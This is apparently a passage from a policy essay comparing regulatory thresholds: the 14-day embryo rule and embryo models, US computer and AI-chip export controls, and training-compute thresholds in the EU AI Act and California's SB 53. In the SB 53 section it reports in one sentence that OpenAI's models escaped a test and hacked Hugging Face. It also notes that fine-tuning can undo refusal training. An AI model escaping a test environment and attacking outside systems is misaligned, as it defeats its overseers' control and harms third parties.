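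A rule based on days doesn't work for embryo models, which may skip fertilisation and implantation, develop at an unpredictable pace, and contain some of an embryo's tissues without the others. Matthews and colleagues give the example of a model that imitates gastrulation, the formation of the three cell layers, which they place at around day 17 in an embryo. The model could reach that stage in fewer than 14 days and without ever forming a primitive streak, so neither part of the British limit would apply to it.

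The 1990 version of the Act started the clock on the day when the egg and sperm "are mixed". A later version starts it on the day when the process of creating the embryo began, which can also cover an embryo made by cloning. Applying the later wording to an embryo model would give a clear number of days, but that number would be a poor measure of how far the model had developed.

### What counts as an embryo?

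The 14-day rule and the rest of the Act apply to a model only if it is legally an embryo. The legal definition of an embryo therefore now largely determines which research is restricted, as the 14-day limit used to.

A House of Commons committee anticipated that definitions based on how an embryo was made, or on what it could do, would face legal challenge or stop working as technology changed. Times Higher Education summarised its report in *UK Parliament Science and Technology Committee Report on Human Reproductive Technologies*. The committee recommended that the law instead specify which embryos doctors may place in a womb, and regulate the rest according to how people create and use them in research.

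Australian law defines an embryo broadly, as any entity whose organised development could take it as far as the primitive streak, however that development began. Researchers therefore can't avoid the law by making an embryo in a new way. But the definition also covers embryo models that their makers regard as quite different from embryos, and the Nuffield Council on Bioethics reports that this interpretation has effectively halted research on models there. Britain currently has the opposite problem, because its framework does not cover models at all. The Council wants Parliament to declare that models are distinct from embryos, ban implanting models for reproduction, and create a supervised scheme for testing further rules. Until then, the main guidance is a voluntary code from 2024.

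Japan has chosen something similar to the Council's first two proposals. According to Kamisato and Akutsu (2026), in *Balancing flexibility and ethical oversight*, Japan's 2026 guidelines treat current models as distinct from embryos, allow fairly flexible oversight and forbid reproductive use. The guidelines also leave room for revision if the science changes, which matters because the distinction may not hold for later models.

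In 2021 the ISSCR tried to sort embryo models by the tissues they contained. *Integrated* models, which contain the tissues of the embryo proper and the supporting tissues that would form the placenta and membranes, needed full review. *Non-integrated* models, which usually lack the supporting tissues, normally only had to be reported. The supporting tissues were a proxy for a model's capacity to develop further.

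The distinction lasted about four years. Researchers realised that a model without those tissues might still develop morally relevant features. As Moris and colleagues describe, the ISSCR's 2025 update instead recommended that local committees review all research on embryo models except the simplest kinds, with oversight "proportionate to the complexity of the model". It isn't clear how a committee should measure complexity, and two committees could easily reach different answers. Progress Educational Trust's *Complexity without ethics* notes that the old distinction was at least clear.

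In 2023, Rivron and colleagues suggested two tests for when an embryo model should count as an embryo. The first was whether models could develop efficiently and faithfully to a given stage in the laboratory. The second was whether equivalent animal models, placed in a womb, became living, fertile animals. Nobody could ethically run the second test on a human model, so the animal result would be another proxy, and a human model might have more or less potential than its mouse or monkey counterpart.

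These tests respond to the fact that some researchers are trying to make a model that is indistinguishable from an embryo, as *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* explains. BMJ's *When embryo-likeness has moral consequences* (2026) argues that if they succeed, the model should have the same moral status as an embryo, because calling it a model doesn't make it matter less. *On the moral (in)equivalence of human embryos and stem cell-derived embryo models* (2025) disputes a similar claim of equivalence. On either view, today's incomplete models are a weak guide to how regulators should treat a complete one. As a model comes to resemble an embryo, it becomes more useful as a substitute, but the case for exempting it from the rules for embryos gets weaker.

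Two proposals from 2026 try to regulate the relevant features more directly. *A two-tier framework for responsible research on human embryo models* (2026) starts from the principle that no model should ever be able to feel. It sets its limits by stage of development and gives days only as a familiar equivalent. The lower tier ends when the neural tube closes, or when a model has both limb buds and a set number of somites, the blocks of tissue that become vertebrae and muscle. An embryo reaches this stage at about day 28. With stricter oversight, research could continue to the equivalent of day 56, which the framework places well before the earliest debated threshold of sentience.

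Moris and colleagues want committees to consider four biological features together instead of using simple cut-offs. These are the stage of development, how far different organs are joined into one system, the potential to reach the fetal stage, and the capacity to form working neural circuits. They also want committees to consider features that might disturb the public, such as a beating heart or a face. Researchers would propose their own end point, say how they would detect it, and apply again before going past it.

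This fits the variety of models much better than a count of days. But it brings back the case-by-case expert investigation that Warnock wanted to avoid, and a committee would need to know a good deal to tell whether a researcher's end point was cautious. The two-tier version is easier to enforce, though it could miss a model that develops neural circuits without limb buds or a normal neural tube. Regulators could probably combine the two by giving committees discretion below a fixed outer limit, as the 1990 Act combined the streak with the calendar.

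### How far the comparison with AI goes

Much of the 14-day rule's durability comes from measuring development in days. Embryos still form the primitive streak at about the same age as they did in 1984, so the rule has not suffered from drift. Embryos also don't develop differently in response to regulation. Researchers do respond to the limit by stopping on day 13, which would look like bunching on a chart, but an embryo stopped on day 13 never reaches the later stages that the rule was meant to prevent. Training compute has neither advantage, because its relation to capability drifts and developers can sometimes make up for using less of it.

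Embryo models are a closer parallel to AI, because the people who make them choose what goes into them. A rule that looks for certain tissues gives researchers a reason to leave those tissues out, whether or not this makes the model less of a moral concern. Moris and colleagues discuss two such workarounds, a genetic "kill switch" that stops a model from developing too far and an anaesthetic that stops it from sensing anything. They point out that a model with a suppressed capacity may raise different questions from one that never had it. AI regulators face a similar problem when a developer trains a model to refuse dangerous requests, because the model may still be able to carry them out.

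A limit on AI set far above existing systems would also restrict little work at first, but that period would probably be shorter. Embryologists had 32 years before anyone came close to their limit, which gave the public time to get used to the rule and the regulator time to earn trust. AI developers could reach such a limit within a few years.

People could support the 14-day limit without agreeing on what it was for, which helped to pass the 1990 Act. But this has made the limit harder to revise, because someone who chose day 14 believing that the embryo becomes an individual around then and someone who chose it to prevent suffering have no common test to apply to day 28. People who fear AI for different reasons, such as misuse or mass unemployment, might also support the same threshold without agreeing on its purpose.

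## Performance limits in computer export controls

Ordinary computers become many times faster in a decade, so a limit on computer speed becomes outdated much sooner than the 14-day rule. The United States has set such limits twice, requiring licences in the 1990s to export fast computers to countries such as China and Russia, and restricting exports of AI chips since October 2022. Both times the target was mainly military, since fast computers help engineers design nuclear weapons, submarines and aircraft, and the proxy was mostly arithmetic speed. The 1990s limits eroded largely because computers across the whole industry became fast enough to exceed them. With the AI chip limits, the main cause was that one company, Nvidia, designed products to fit under them.

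### Theoretical operations per second

The 1990s rules rated computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). Manufacturers calculated the rating from a machine's design, without running programs on it. A 64-bit operation counted in full, and a less precise 32-bit operation as two-thirds.

In January 1996 the government sorted countries into four tiers. Buyers in Western Europe and Japan needed no licence, and sales to countries such as Iran and Libya were essentially illegal. Most of the argument was about tier 3, a group of about 50 countries that included China, Russia, India and Israel. An exporter needed a licence to sell a computer there if its rating was above these limits:

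| Announced | Civilian buyers (MTOPS) | Military buyers (MTOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |

The civilian limit rose 27-fold in six years, which means it doubled about every 15 months.

The limits did restrict buyers at first. In 1998, the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, reported in *Export Controls* that tier 3 countries couldn't freely buy machines above 2,000 MTOPS from non-US suppliers. The machines that Russia, China and India had built themselves also seemed to be limited, according to the report.

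Ordinary computers then caught up with the limits. By August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor was rated at 3,000 to 4,000 MTOPS, according to GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), so a single chip exceeded the 1996 military limit. Manufacturers expected to sell a 6,100 MTOPS processor that autumn, and a machine with two of those would have exceeded the old civilian limit as well. Officials also expected eight-processor machines rated at 26,000 MTOPS to be widely available by early 2001, and they set the new limit just above that, at 28,000.

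If the limit had stayed at 7,000 MTOPS, exporters would soon have needed licences for many office servers, hardly any of which would have gone near a weapons laboratory. The same drift brings ordinary houses under a mansion tax. Raising the limit avoided this, but a computer that could help design a warhead in 1996 could still do so in 2002. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) cites a 2001 government study, which concluded that computers with an effective performance of 10,000 MTOPS or more would be of significant use to China's nuclear weapons designers. The January 2002 limit was 19 times as high, and machines at or below it could meet 98% of the American military's own computing needs.

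Defense Department officials told GAO that the administration had based the 190,000 threshold on the market and on its view of what it could still control, rather than on military uses. The threshold therefore no longer reflected a judgement about which computers were dangerous.

The government also depended on the industry for its forecasts. An industry coalition had asked for the 2002 increase, and companies told officials that servers with 32 of Intel's Itanium processors, rated at close to 190,000 MTOPS, would be widely available early that year. GAO contacted the ten manufacturers named in the President's report and found that only one, Unisys, was making such a server and that several of the others had no plans to. GAO called the increase premature. The industry was right that more powerful servers were coming, but it had an obvious interest in exaggerating how soon they would arrive.

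### Clusters of cheap machines

The licence rules applied to individual machines, but buyers could link many small ones together. By 1999 engineers had used readily available parts to build such *clusters* with ratings of up to about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the limit the government set the following year. About twenty of the fastest mass-market processors of August 2000 would have had the same combined rating. One Indian facility on the government's list of risky foreign buyers was advertising its own cluster design.

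Lowering the limit wouldn't have helped, because a regulator would then have had to control nearly every personal computer in the world. GAO concluded in 2000 that controlling individual machines was ineffective. In 2002, the State Department told GAO that nobody could effectively control high-performance computers any more.

An October 2001 Defense Department analysis, however, concluded that a cluster was not comparable to a single high performance computer. Officials at Los Alamos, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, had told GAO that clusters were harder to run than to build. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of separate problems by hand. On this view, the higher limits let China and others buy machines that they had found difficult to build themselves.

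Each department may have been right about a different kind of problem. A cluster does well when the work splits into independent pieces, but badly when each piece constantly depends on results from the others, as in many physical simulations, because the processors spend their time waiting for the network. MTOPS ratings didn't reflect this difference because they depended heavily on clock speed and ignored how quickly a processor could fetch data from memory or exchange data with other processors. In 1997 a group of officials, academics and people from industry found that the ratings could be wrong by a factor of two even for complete systems, and expected the errors to grow.

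### Adjusted Peak Performance

In December 2005 the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls, agreed to replace the formula. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) adopted the new one in BIS's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006). *Adjusted Peak Performance* (APP) starts from each processor's peak rate R of 64-bit floating-point operations and multiplies it by a weight W:

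APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

The weight W is 0.9 for vector processors, which apply one instruction to a long list of numbers at once, and 0.3 for all others. Vector processors were typical of purpose-built supercomputers, so the weights made the rule stricter for specialised machines than for computers made of ordinary parts. The unit is the weighted teraflop (WT), a trillion weighted operations per second.

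The change of formula also in effect raised the limit substantially, at least for machines like the Itanium server. Under the old formula, each of the server's 32 processors contributed about 5,900 MTOPS, for a total just under the limit. The 800 MHz version of the same processor could perform at most 3.2 billion 64-bit operations per second, so the server's rating under the new formula was 32 × 0.0032 × 0.3, or about 0.03 WT. The new limit was 0.75 WT, about 24 times that rating.

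APP was still a peak arithmetic rate calculated for a single computer, so it did little to solve the problems of drift and clusters. The 1998 law on computer exports required the President to assess how foreign militaries might use the newly decontrolled machines. GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that the latest justification still didn't fully comply. Ten years later, BIS's *Wassenaar Arrangement 2015 Plenary Agreements Implementation* (2016) raised the APP limit too.

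### Chips built to pass the test

On 7 October 2022 BIS introduced a limit on individual AI chips. An exporter needed a licence to sell a chip to China if it met both of these conditions:

- its speed in trillions of operations per second (TOPS), multiplied by the number of bits in each operation, was 4,800 or more
- it could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more.

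Multiplying operations per second by the number of bits in each operation stops a manufacturer from changing the result by quoting the chip's speed at a different precision. Nvidia's A100, for example, performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 624 trillion 8-bit ones, and the product is 4,992 either way. That was 4% over the performance limit. The A100's link to other chips runs at 600 GB/s, which was exactly the limit on transfer speed.

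The controls applied only to chips that met both conditions, so a seller could avoid them by reducing whichever kind of performance customers valued less. About a month later, Nvidia announced the A800, which matched the A100's arithmetic performance but had a link speed of 400 GB/s. Nvidia said openly that the chip complied with the government's test, so nobody had to infer its intentions from a statistical cluster, as economists did with Japanese cars. It then made the H800, a version of its much faster H100 with the link speed cut from 900 GB/s to 400. The H800's arithmetic score was more than three times the limit.

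The slower link was a handicap because developers train large models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. Slow links also kept 1990s clusters from matching supercomputers in some kinds of work. But engineers can partly make up for a slower link by arranging the work so that chips calculate while data is in transit. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported doing this when it trained its V3 model, released in December 2024, on 2,048 H800s.

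BIS changed the test in October 2023, explaining that chips below the 2022 limits had still been useful for training advanced AI with military applications (quoted in Export Compliance Daily). It removed the condition on link speed, which Nvidia had designed its products for China around, as Georgetown University's CSET points out. The arithmetic score, now defined more exactly and called *total processing performance* (TPP), kept its limit of 4,800. BIS added a second measure, *performance density*, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip over either limit now needed a licence (BIS 2023), so cutting one feature was no longer enough to avoid the requirement.

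The performance density limit deals with a version of the cluster problem. *BIS Strengthens Export Controls Targeting China's Acquisition of Semiconductor Equipment*, a law firm's alert, describes the workaround BIS had in mind, combining many smaller chips to match a restricted one. If a manufacturer cut an A100 in half, each half would have a TPP of 2,496, well below the limit of 4,800, but its density would still be about 6.0. The density limit was 5.92 for any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600, so both halves would need a licence. A manufacturer could not easily lower the density by making the chip bigger, because Nvidia's best chips were already close to the largest size that the printing machines can produce.

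BIS also added a band of weaker data-centre chips, below these limits, that exporters had to report before selling. A chip fell into the band if its TPP was at least 2,400 and its density at least 1.6, or if its TPP was at least 1,600 and its density at least 3.2. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9, so it fell just short of the first combination on TPP and of the second on density. The table applies the two tests to Nvidia's published figures. "Over" means the chip needed a licence for China.

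| Chip | TPP | Link speed (GB/s) | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | 6.0 | Over | Over |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | 6.0 | Under | Over |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 | 19.4 | Under | Over |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 2.9 | Under | Under |

Nvidia designed both the H800 and the H20 to fit export limits, but the limits were not equally effective. The H800 kept nearly everything that made the H100 useful. The H20 had 85% less arithmetic speed than the H100, which made it much worse for training, so the 2023 test still achieved a good part of its purpose.

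The H20 kept high memory and link speeds. It could read 4,000 GB/s from its memory, compared with 3,350 for the H100. A chip that is generating an answer must fetch much of the model from memory for every token, and often spends more time on that than on arithmetic, so the H20 was good at running models. Memory speed mattered more as developers let models work longer on each answer, but the formula didn't measure it. In December 2024 BIS restricted exports of some high-bandwidth memory, but the H20 came with its memory in the same package and stayed on sale. The government stopped those sales in April 2025 by telling Nvidia that it needed a licence to export the H20 or any chip that matched its memory or link speed. In July it said that it would grant the licences.

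### The rules in late 2026

The next change deliberately loosened the controls. After a summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, a chip with the same arithmetic speed as the H100 and more memory. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect in January. Exporters still need licences, but if a chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory speed is below 6,500 GB/s, BIS now considers applications for China case by case instead of presuming that it will refuse them.

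This time BIS seems to have set the limit to fit the products. It names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200's TPP is about 15,800, nearly seven times that of the H20. By AMD's figures, the MI325X's TPP is about 20,900, within half a per cent of the limit.

BIS also made it harder to design a chip to fit the new limit. Only chips already on sale in the United States when the rule appeared can qualify, and applicants must explain any change to a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must test samples before export. Shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. None of the earlier formulas limited quantity, although a buyer can make up for slower chips by using more of them.

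The latest rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies had been renting restricted chips in foreign data centres, which a limit on shipments to China doesn't prevent. Exporters now need a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides a large amount of computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion, unless the buyer is American.

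"A large amount" means more than 12 million TPP in total, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is about 760 H200s. Running at 40% of peak 16-bit speed, they would take nearly 13 months to perform the 10^25 operations at which the EU's duties begin.

The total covers data centres that operate as a linked whole, so BIS now counts the cluster, which the rules of the 1990s never did. A customer might avoid the limit by renting slightly less than that amount at each of several unlinked sites, though training one model across them would be difficult. Morrison Foerster, a law firm, has already advised operators to check whether their sites count as linked and to consider separating the computing that serves Chinese customers.

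### Did the limits achieve anything?

The effect of the limits in the 1990s is mostly unknown because the government hardly tried to measure it. GAO complained repeatedly that nobody had assessed what foreign militaries could do with the computers. Licensing stopped few sales by 2001, when exporters applied for 16 licences for machines at or above 85,000 MTOPS and received 15. Licences usually restricted where the computer could be kept and how the buyer could use it, but American officials in China had a backlog of more than 700 inspections. Even so, GAO's findings in 1998 suggest that the limits delayed some purchases for a few years, while American companies had little foreign competition.

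There is more evidence about the AI chip limits, and it is mixed. The research firm SemiAnalysis says its data shows that chips together drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts reached China despite the restrictions (AIAIAI.FYI, *SemiAnalysis*, 2026). If each chip needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, that is about a million chips. Smuggling on this scale is an enforcement failure that a better formula wouldn't have prevented.

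Chinese companies would have had less reason to smuggle chips or rent them abroad if they could have bought enough at home. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies have delayed or cancelled since the November rule. The rule is only a few weeks old, and some of that business may return once operators obtain licences. The limits have probably made computing scarcer and more expensive for Chinese developers without cutting them off from it.

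The controls may also have helped Nvidia's Chinese competitors. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported that Chinese-made chips had cornered the local market by the time the first H200s arrived in August 2026. China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022, so it's hard to say how much of this the controls caused.

The Chinese government now restricts H200 imports too. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October and then stopped shipping them, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Around 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November because the Chinese government hadn't approved large-scale imports. The number of American chips in China is therefore a much weaker measure of how well the American limits work than it used to be.

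## Training-compute thresholds

Unlike export controls, which limit who can buy fast chips, a training-compute threshold attaches duties to any model whose training used more than a set number of operations. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 set the first one in October 2023, at 10^26 operations, which was more than any known model had used. California and New York later copied that number, while the EU chose 10^25.

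| Law | Threshold (operations) | What follows above it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Duties to test the model, reduce serious risks, report incidents and keep the model secure | In force, with fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the federal government on training, security and safety tests | Revoked in January 2025 |
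| US AI Diffusion Framework | 10^26 | Export controls on the model itself | Withdrawn in May 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 | Public reports on new models and reports of serious incidents, plus a published safety framework from large developers | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 | Duties similar to California's | Signed in December 2025, in force from 1 January 2027 |

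According to Fenwick's *Technological Challenges for Regulatory Thresholds of AI Compute*, the executive order used its training-compute threshold to determine both which developers had to report to the government and which models counted as capable of malicious cyber activity.

California combines the threshold with a test of the developer's size. The heaviest duties fall on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue (Maginative, *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*). Legislators narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, raising the revenue line from $100 million and excluding models below the compute threshold, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. Illinois has since enacted a law on the most advanced models too. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three state laws as built around transparency,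 safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California may soon go further. OpenAI had opposed SB 53, but in August 2026 it asked the state to strengthen the law after its models escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). In November a state report recommended baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout development and a power to order emergency shutdowns (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*). If the state adopts standards for all companies, the 10^26 threshold will matter less, because developers below it will also have some duties.

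### Why governments chose compute

A developer can work out a model's training compute before training begins by multiplying the number of chips, their peak speed, the running time and the share of peak speed that the chips reach. Nvidia's H100, for instance, has a peak speed of about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. At 40% of that speed, 10^25 operations take about seven million chip-hours, so 10,000 chips would need about a month. If a chip costs $3 an hour to rent, the run costs about $21 million, and a run of 10^26 operations costs ten times as much.

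An inspector can check the developer's figure afterwards. Data centre records and invoices show how many chip-hours the developer used, and the rule of six operations per parameter per token gives a separate estimate. If the two estimates differ widely, at least one is wrong. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* relies on these properties and on the cost of compute, which keeps universities and small companies below the threshold without a special exemption.

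Compute is less closely tied to ability. As developers add compute, a model's error in predicting text falls smoothly, but its success at particular tasks can jump. The same article reports that early versions of GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test, and that scores then rose sharply at around 2 × 10^22 operations. Some researchers think such jumps come mostly from all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for nearly right answers. The article replies that such scoring is often appropriate, since a nearly right sum is still wrong. On either view, a regulator who knows only the number of operations can estimate roughly how good a model is overall, but not whether it can do a particular dangerous task.

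In comments to a California working group, the Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) acknowledged that models don't usually change category when they pass "some talismanic number". It added that the same is true of thresholds in every area of government, and that governments use them anyway.

### The same ability for fewer operations

Training compute suffers from drift because developers keep improving their *algorithmic efficiency*, the amount of capability they get from a given number of operations. Suppose an ability takes C₀ operations to produce today and efficiency improves g-fold each year. After t years, it takes

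C(t) = C₀ / g^t.

If g is 3, an ability that once took 10^25 operations takes 27 times fewer after three years, or about 3.7 × 10^23. If g is 6, as Ho and colleagues estimated from their capability index, it takes 216 times fewer, or about 4.6 × 10^22.

Three years is a realistic period to consider, since the EU's number dates from 2023. At the sixfold rate, a model with the ability that legislators associated with 10^25 operations could now be below even the Commission's lower line of 10^23, the one for general-purpose models. To find how long an ability takes to fall from C₀ to some line c, one can rearrange the formula:

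t = ln(C₀/c) / ln g.

Falling from 10^25 to 10^23 takes 4.2 years at the threefold rate and 2.6 years at the sixfold rate.

### How fast is efficiency improving?

Estimates of g range from about 3 to 60. The best-known comes from a 2024 paper by Ho and others, which used data from 2012 to 2023 and found that the pretraining compute needed for a given level of ability fell about threefold a year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, compares three figures: a halving about every eight months from the research group Epoch AI, a guess of about fourfold a year from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and an estimate of threefold a year from *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach and colleagues, 2025). The figures agree closely, but the essay argues that they describe quite different things.

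Gundlach and colleagues measured the cost of running models rather than training them, which is the main difference when applying their results to a training threshold. To isolate the improvement in inference, they tracked falling prices for models that anyone can download, where competition should keep prices near costs, and divided out the fall in hardware prices. Training and inference needn't improve at the same speed. For instance, developers sometimes train a small model for longer than is efficient so that it will be cheap to run.

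MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, 16-fold to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025. It fits a line through the models that reached a given score with less training compute than any earlier model. The estimate also includes improvements in training after pretraining.

| Estimate | g | Time for the requirement to halve | Operations needed after three years, from 10^25 |
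|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and others (2024) | 3 | 7.6 months | 3.7 × 10^23 |
| Amodei's guess | 4 | 6 months | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | 6 | 4.6 months | 4.6 × 10^22 |
| MIRI, low | 16 | 3 months | 2.4 × 10^21 |
| MIRI, high | 60 | 2 months | 4.6 × 10^19 |

The last row can't be right as a forecast. A single H100 could perform 4.6 × 10^19 operations in about a day and a half, and nobody expects to reproduce a leading model of 2023 that way. A 60-fold rate might still hold for a year or so, because it measures *catch-up*, the speed at which later developers match what others have already done. Later developers can learn from published methods and from the answers of stronger models, which the first developer to reach that level couldn't do. The estimate may also be somewhat too high, because picking the models with the lowest estimated compute for their scores tends to select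 those whose compute outsiders underestimated.

A constant g is a simplification, because some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* discusses experiments on the Transformer, the design that nearly all language models have used since 2017, when most used the LSTM. Switching from the LSTM to the Transformer cut the compute needed about 6-fold at 10^15 operations and 28-fold at 10^17. Extrapolating to the amount of compute researchers used when they introduced the Transformer gives about 91-fold. If most progress works like this, part of the measured improvement comes from developers using more compute, and those who use little compute get less of it. The requirement would then fall more slowly as it got smaller, and the lower rows of the table would be even less believable.

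Training after pretraining adds more uncertainty. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* lists the rate at which this training improves as one of the big open problems.

For a regulator worried about dangerous abilities spreading, the catch-up rate is probably the right rate to use over short periods. A dangerous model is most likely to fall below the threshold when an unusually efficient developer builds it, and the average developer's efficiency is a poor guide to that case. Over three years or more, a rate between threefold and sixfold a year seems a safer assumption. Even at threefold, the compute needed for an ability that first took 10^25 operations would fall to well under a tenth of the threshold in three years.

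### Reinforcement learning, distillation and longer answers

Developers have also found new ways to use compute. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, speeding up around April 2024. The length of tasks that models can complete, a separate measure, began growing 40% faster in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when developers turned to reinforcement learning and to *reasoning models*, which work through a problem at length before answering. The timing doesn't prove that these methods caused the acceleration, but nobody has a much better explanation.

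Whether a new method counts as substitution depends on which operations the law includes in its total. The EU total covers every activity meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, including pretraining, generating synthetic data and *fine-tuning*, which is further training on more specific material. California's total covers the original training run plus later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes. Both totals therefore still include operations that a developer moves from pretraining to reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning adds more capability per operation, the effect is drift.

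*Distillation* is harder to deal with. A developer trains a small "student" model on the answers of a large "teacher", and the student often performs much closer to the teacher than its own training compute would suggest. Suppose a teacher with 500 billion parameters was trained on 20 trillion tokens, which took about 6 × 10^25 operations. The teacher then generates a trillion tokens of training material. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 10^24 operations. Training a student with 20 billion parameters on that material takes another 1.2 × 10^23.

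The student's training alone used 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP. Adding the compute used to generate the synthetic data, as the EU does, brings the total to about 1.1 × 10^24, a ninth of the threshold. The student would exceed 10^25 only if the total included the teacher's training. That rule would be harsh on anyone who used a few answers from a popular model, and the student's developer might not know how much compute the teacher had used.

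The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million, no matter how little compute the training used. The legislature and the governor then agreed on amendments that brought the law much closer to California's.

| Does the total include it? | EU AI Act | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
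| Reinforcement learning and fine-tuning by the developer | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data | Yes | No explicit rule |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No explicit rule | No explicit rule |
| Compute spent on answering | No | No |

Compute used for answering is the clearest substitute for training compute. The law could hardly include it in a single total for the model, because customers choose how much to use after training ends. Letting a model work for longer helps most on tasks where it can check its own progress, such as mathematics, programming and, in part, finding weaknesses in software.

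Other companies can modify a finished model. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines treat a company as the provider of a new model only if its modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the modification would have to use more than 10^25. If the company can't find out how much compute the original used, the cutoff is instead a third of the relevant threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk.

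This spares the many businesses that adapt a model to their own documents. But fine-tuning can greatly change a model's behaviour with very few operations, and can undo its training to refuse dangerous requests. SB 1047, an earlier Californian bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, had a similar gap. It would have treated a fine-tuned version of a covered model as a separate covered model only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The original developer still has duties under either approach, although it may have no control over what others do with a model they have downloaded.

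### Too many models over one line, too few over the other

The number of models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the EU's threshold, is rising quickly. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimate that there were about 30 in April 2025, including 2 above 10^26. They forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, with a median of 165, and 45 to 148 above 10^26, with a median of 81. Both ranges are 90% confidence intervals.

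The forecast starts from the total compute that the industry will use for AI, which is projected to grow about fourfold a year. It assigns 40% of that compute to training models for public release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% after that. It then divides the training compute among models of different sizes in roughly the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. In 2023, for example, about 90% of training compute went to models within a factor of ten of the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra. The forecast therefore assumes that developers will keep putting most of their training compute into a few very large models.

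The figures are not a forecast of how many models the EU will regulate. They include models released only in China and models that produce only images or video, which may fall outside the duties. They leave out modified versions and unreleased models. Andrš (2026) argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the AI Act may also apply to models a company keeps for its own use.

If the number of models above 10^25 FLOP grew at a constant percentage rate from 30 in April 2025 to 165 at the end of 2028, there would be about 65 at the end of 2026. This broadly fits reporting from April by Bertuzzi (2026), who wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably pass the threshold in the coming months. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to use its power to update the threshold, but it hadn't committed to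 doing so.

The higher threshold, 10^26 operations, can instead miss frontier models. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 fell below it, many of them considerably, and some of those below it advanced the frontier, according to Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. The total includes reinforcement learning, as Sam McCandlish of Anthropic confirmed in a post cited by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, so the low figure is not just the result of leaving out later stages of training.

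Kaplan's article is mostly about prediction error, but his figure on compute matters for SB 53. If even one Anthropic model exceeds 10^26, the company must publish a safety framework, because its revenue is far above $500 million. But it must publish a report with a new model only if that model exceeds the threshold. A company in Anthropic's position could release one of the best models in the world, trained with less compute than the threshold, without having to publish a report on it. Anthropic publishes such reports anyway, but the law is partly meant for companies that wouldn't do so voluntarily.

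This is probably not bunching. A developer trying to avoid the law would have reason to stop just short of 10^26, but not to use considerably less. California's duties are also light compared with the value of a better model. Efficiency seems enough to explain the pattern, especially since Kaplan credits better algorithms with most of the recent growth in capability.

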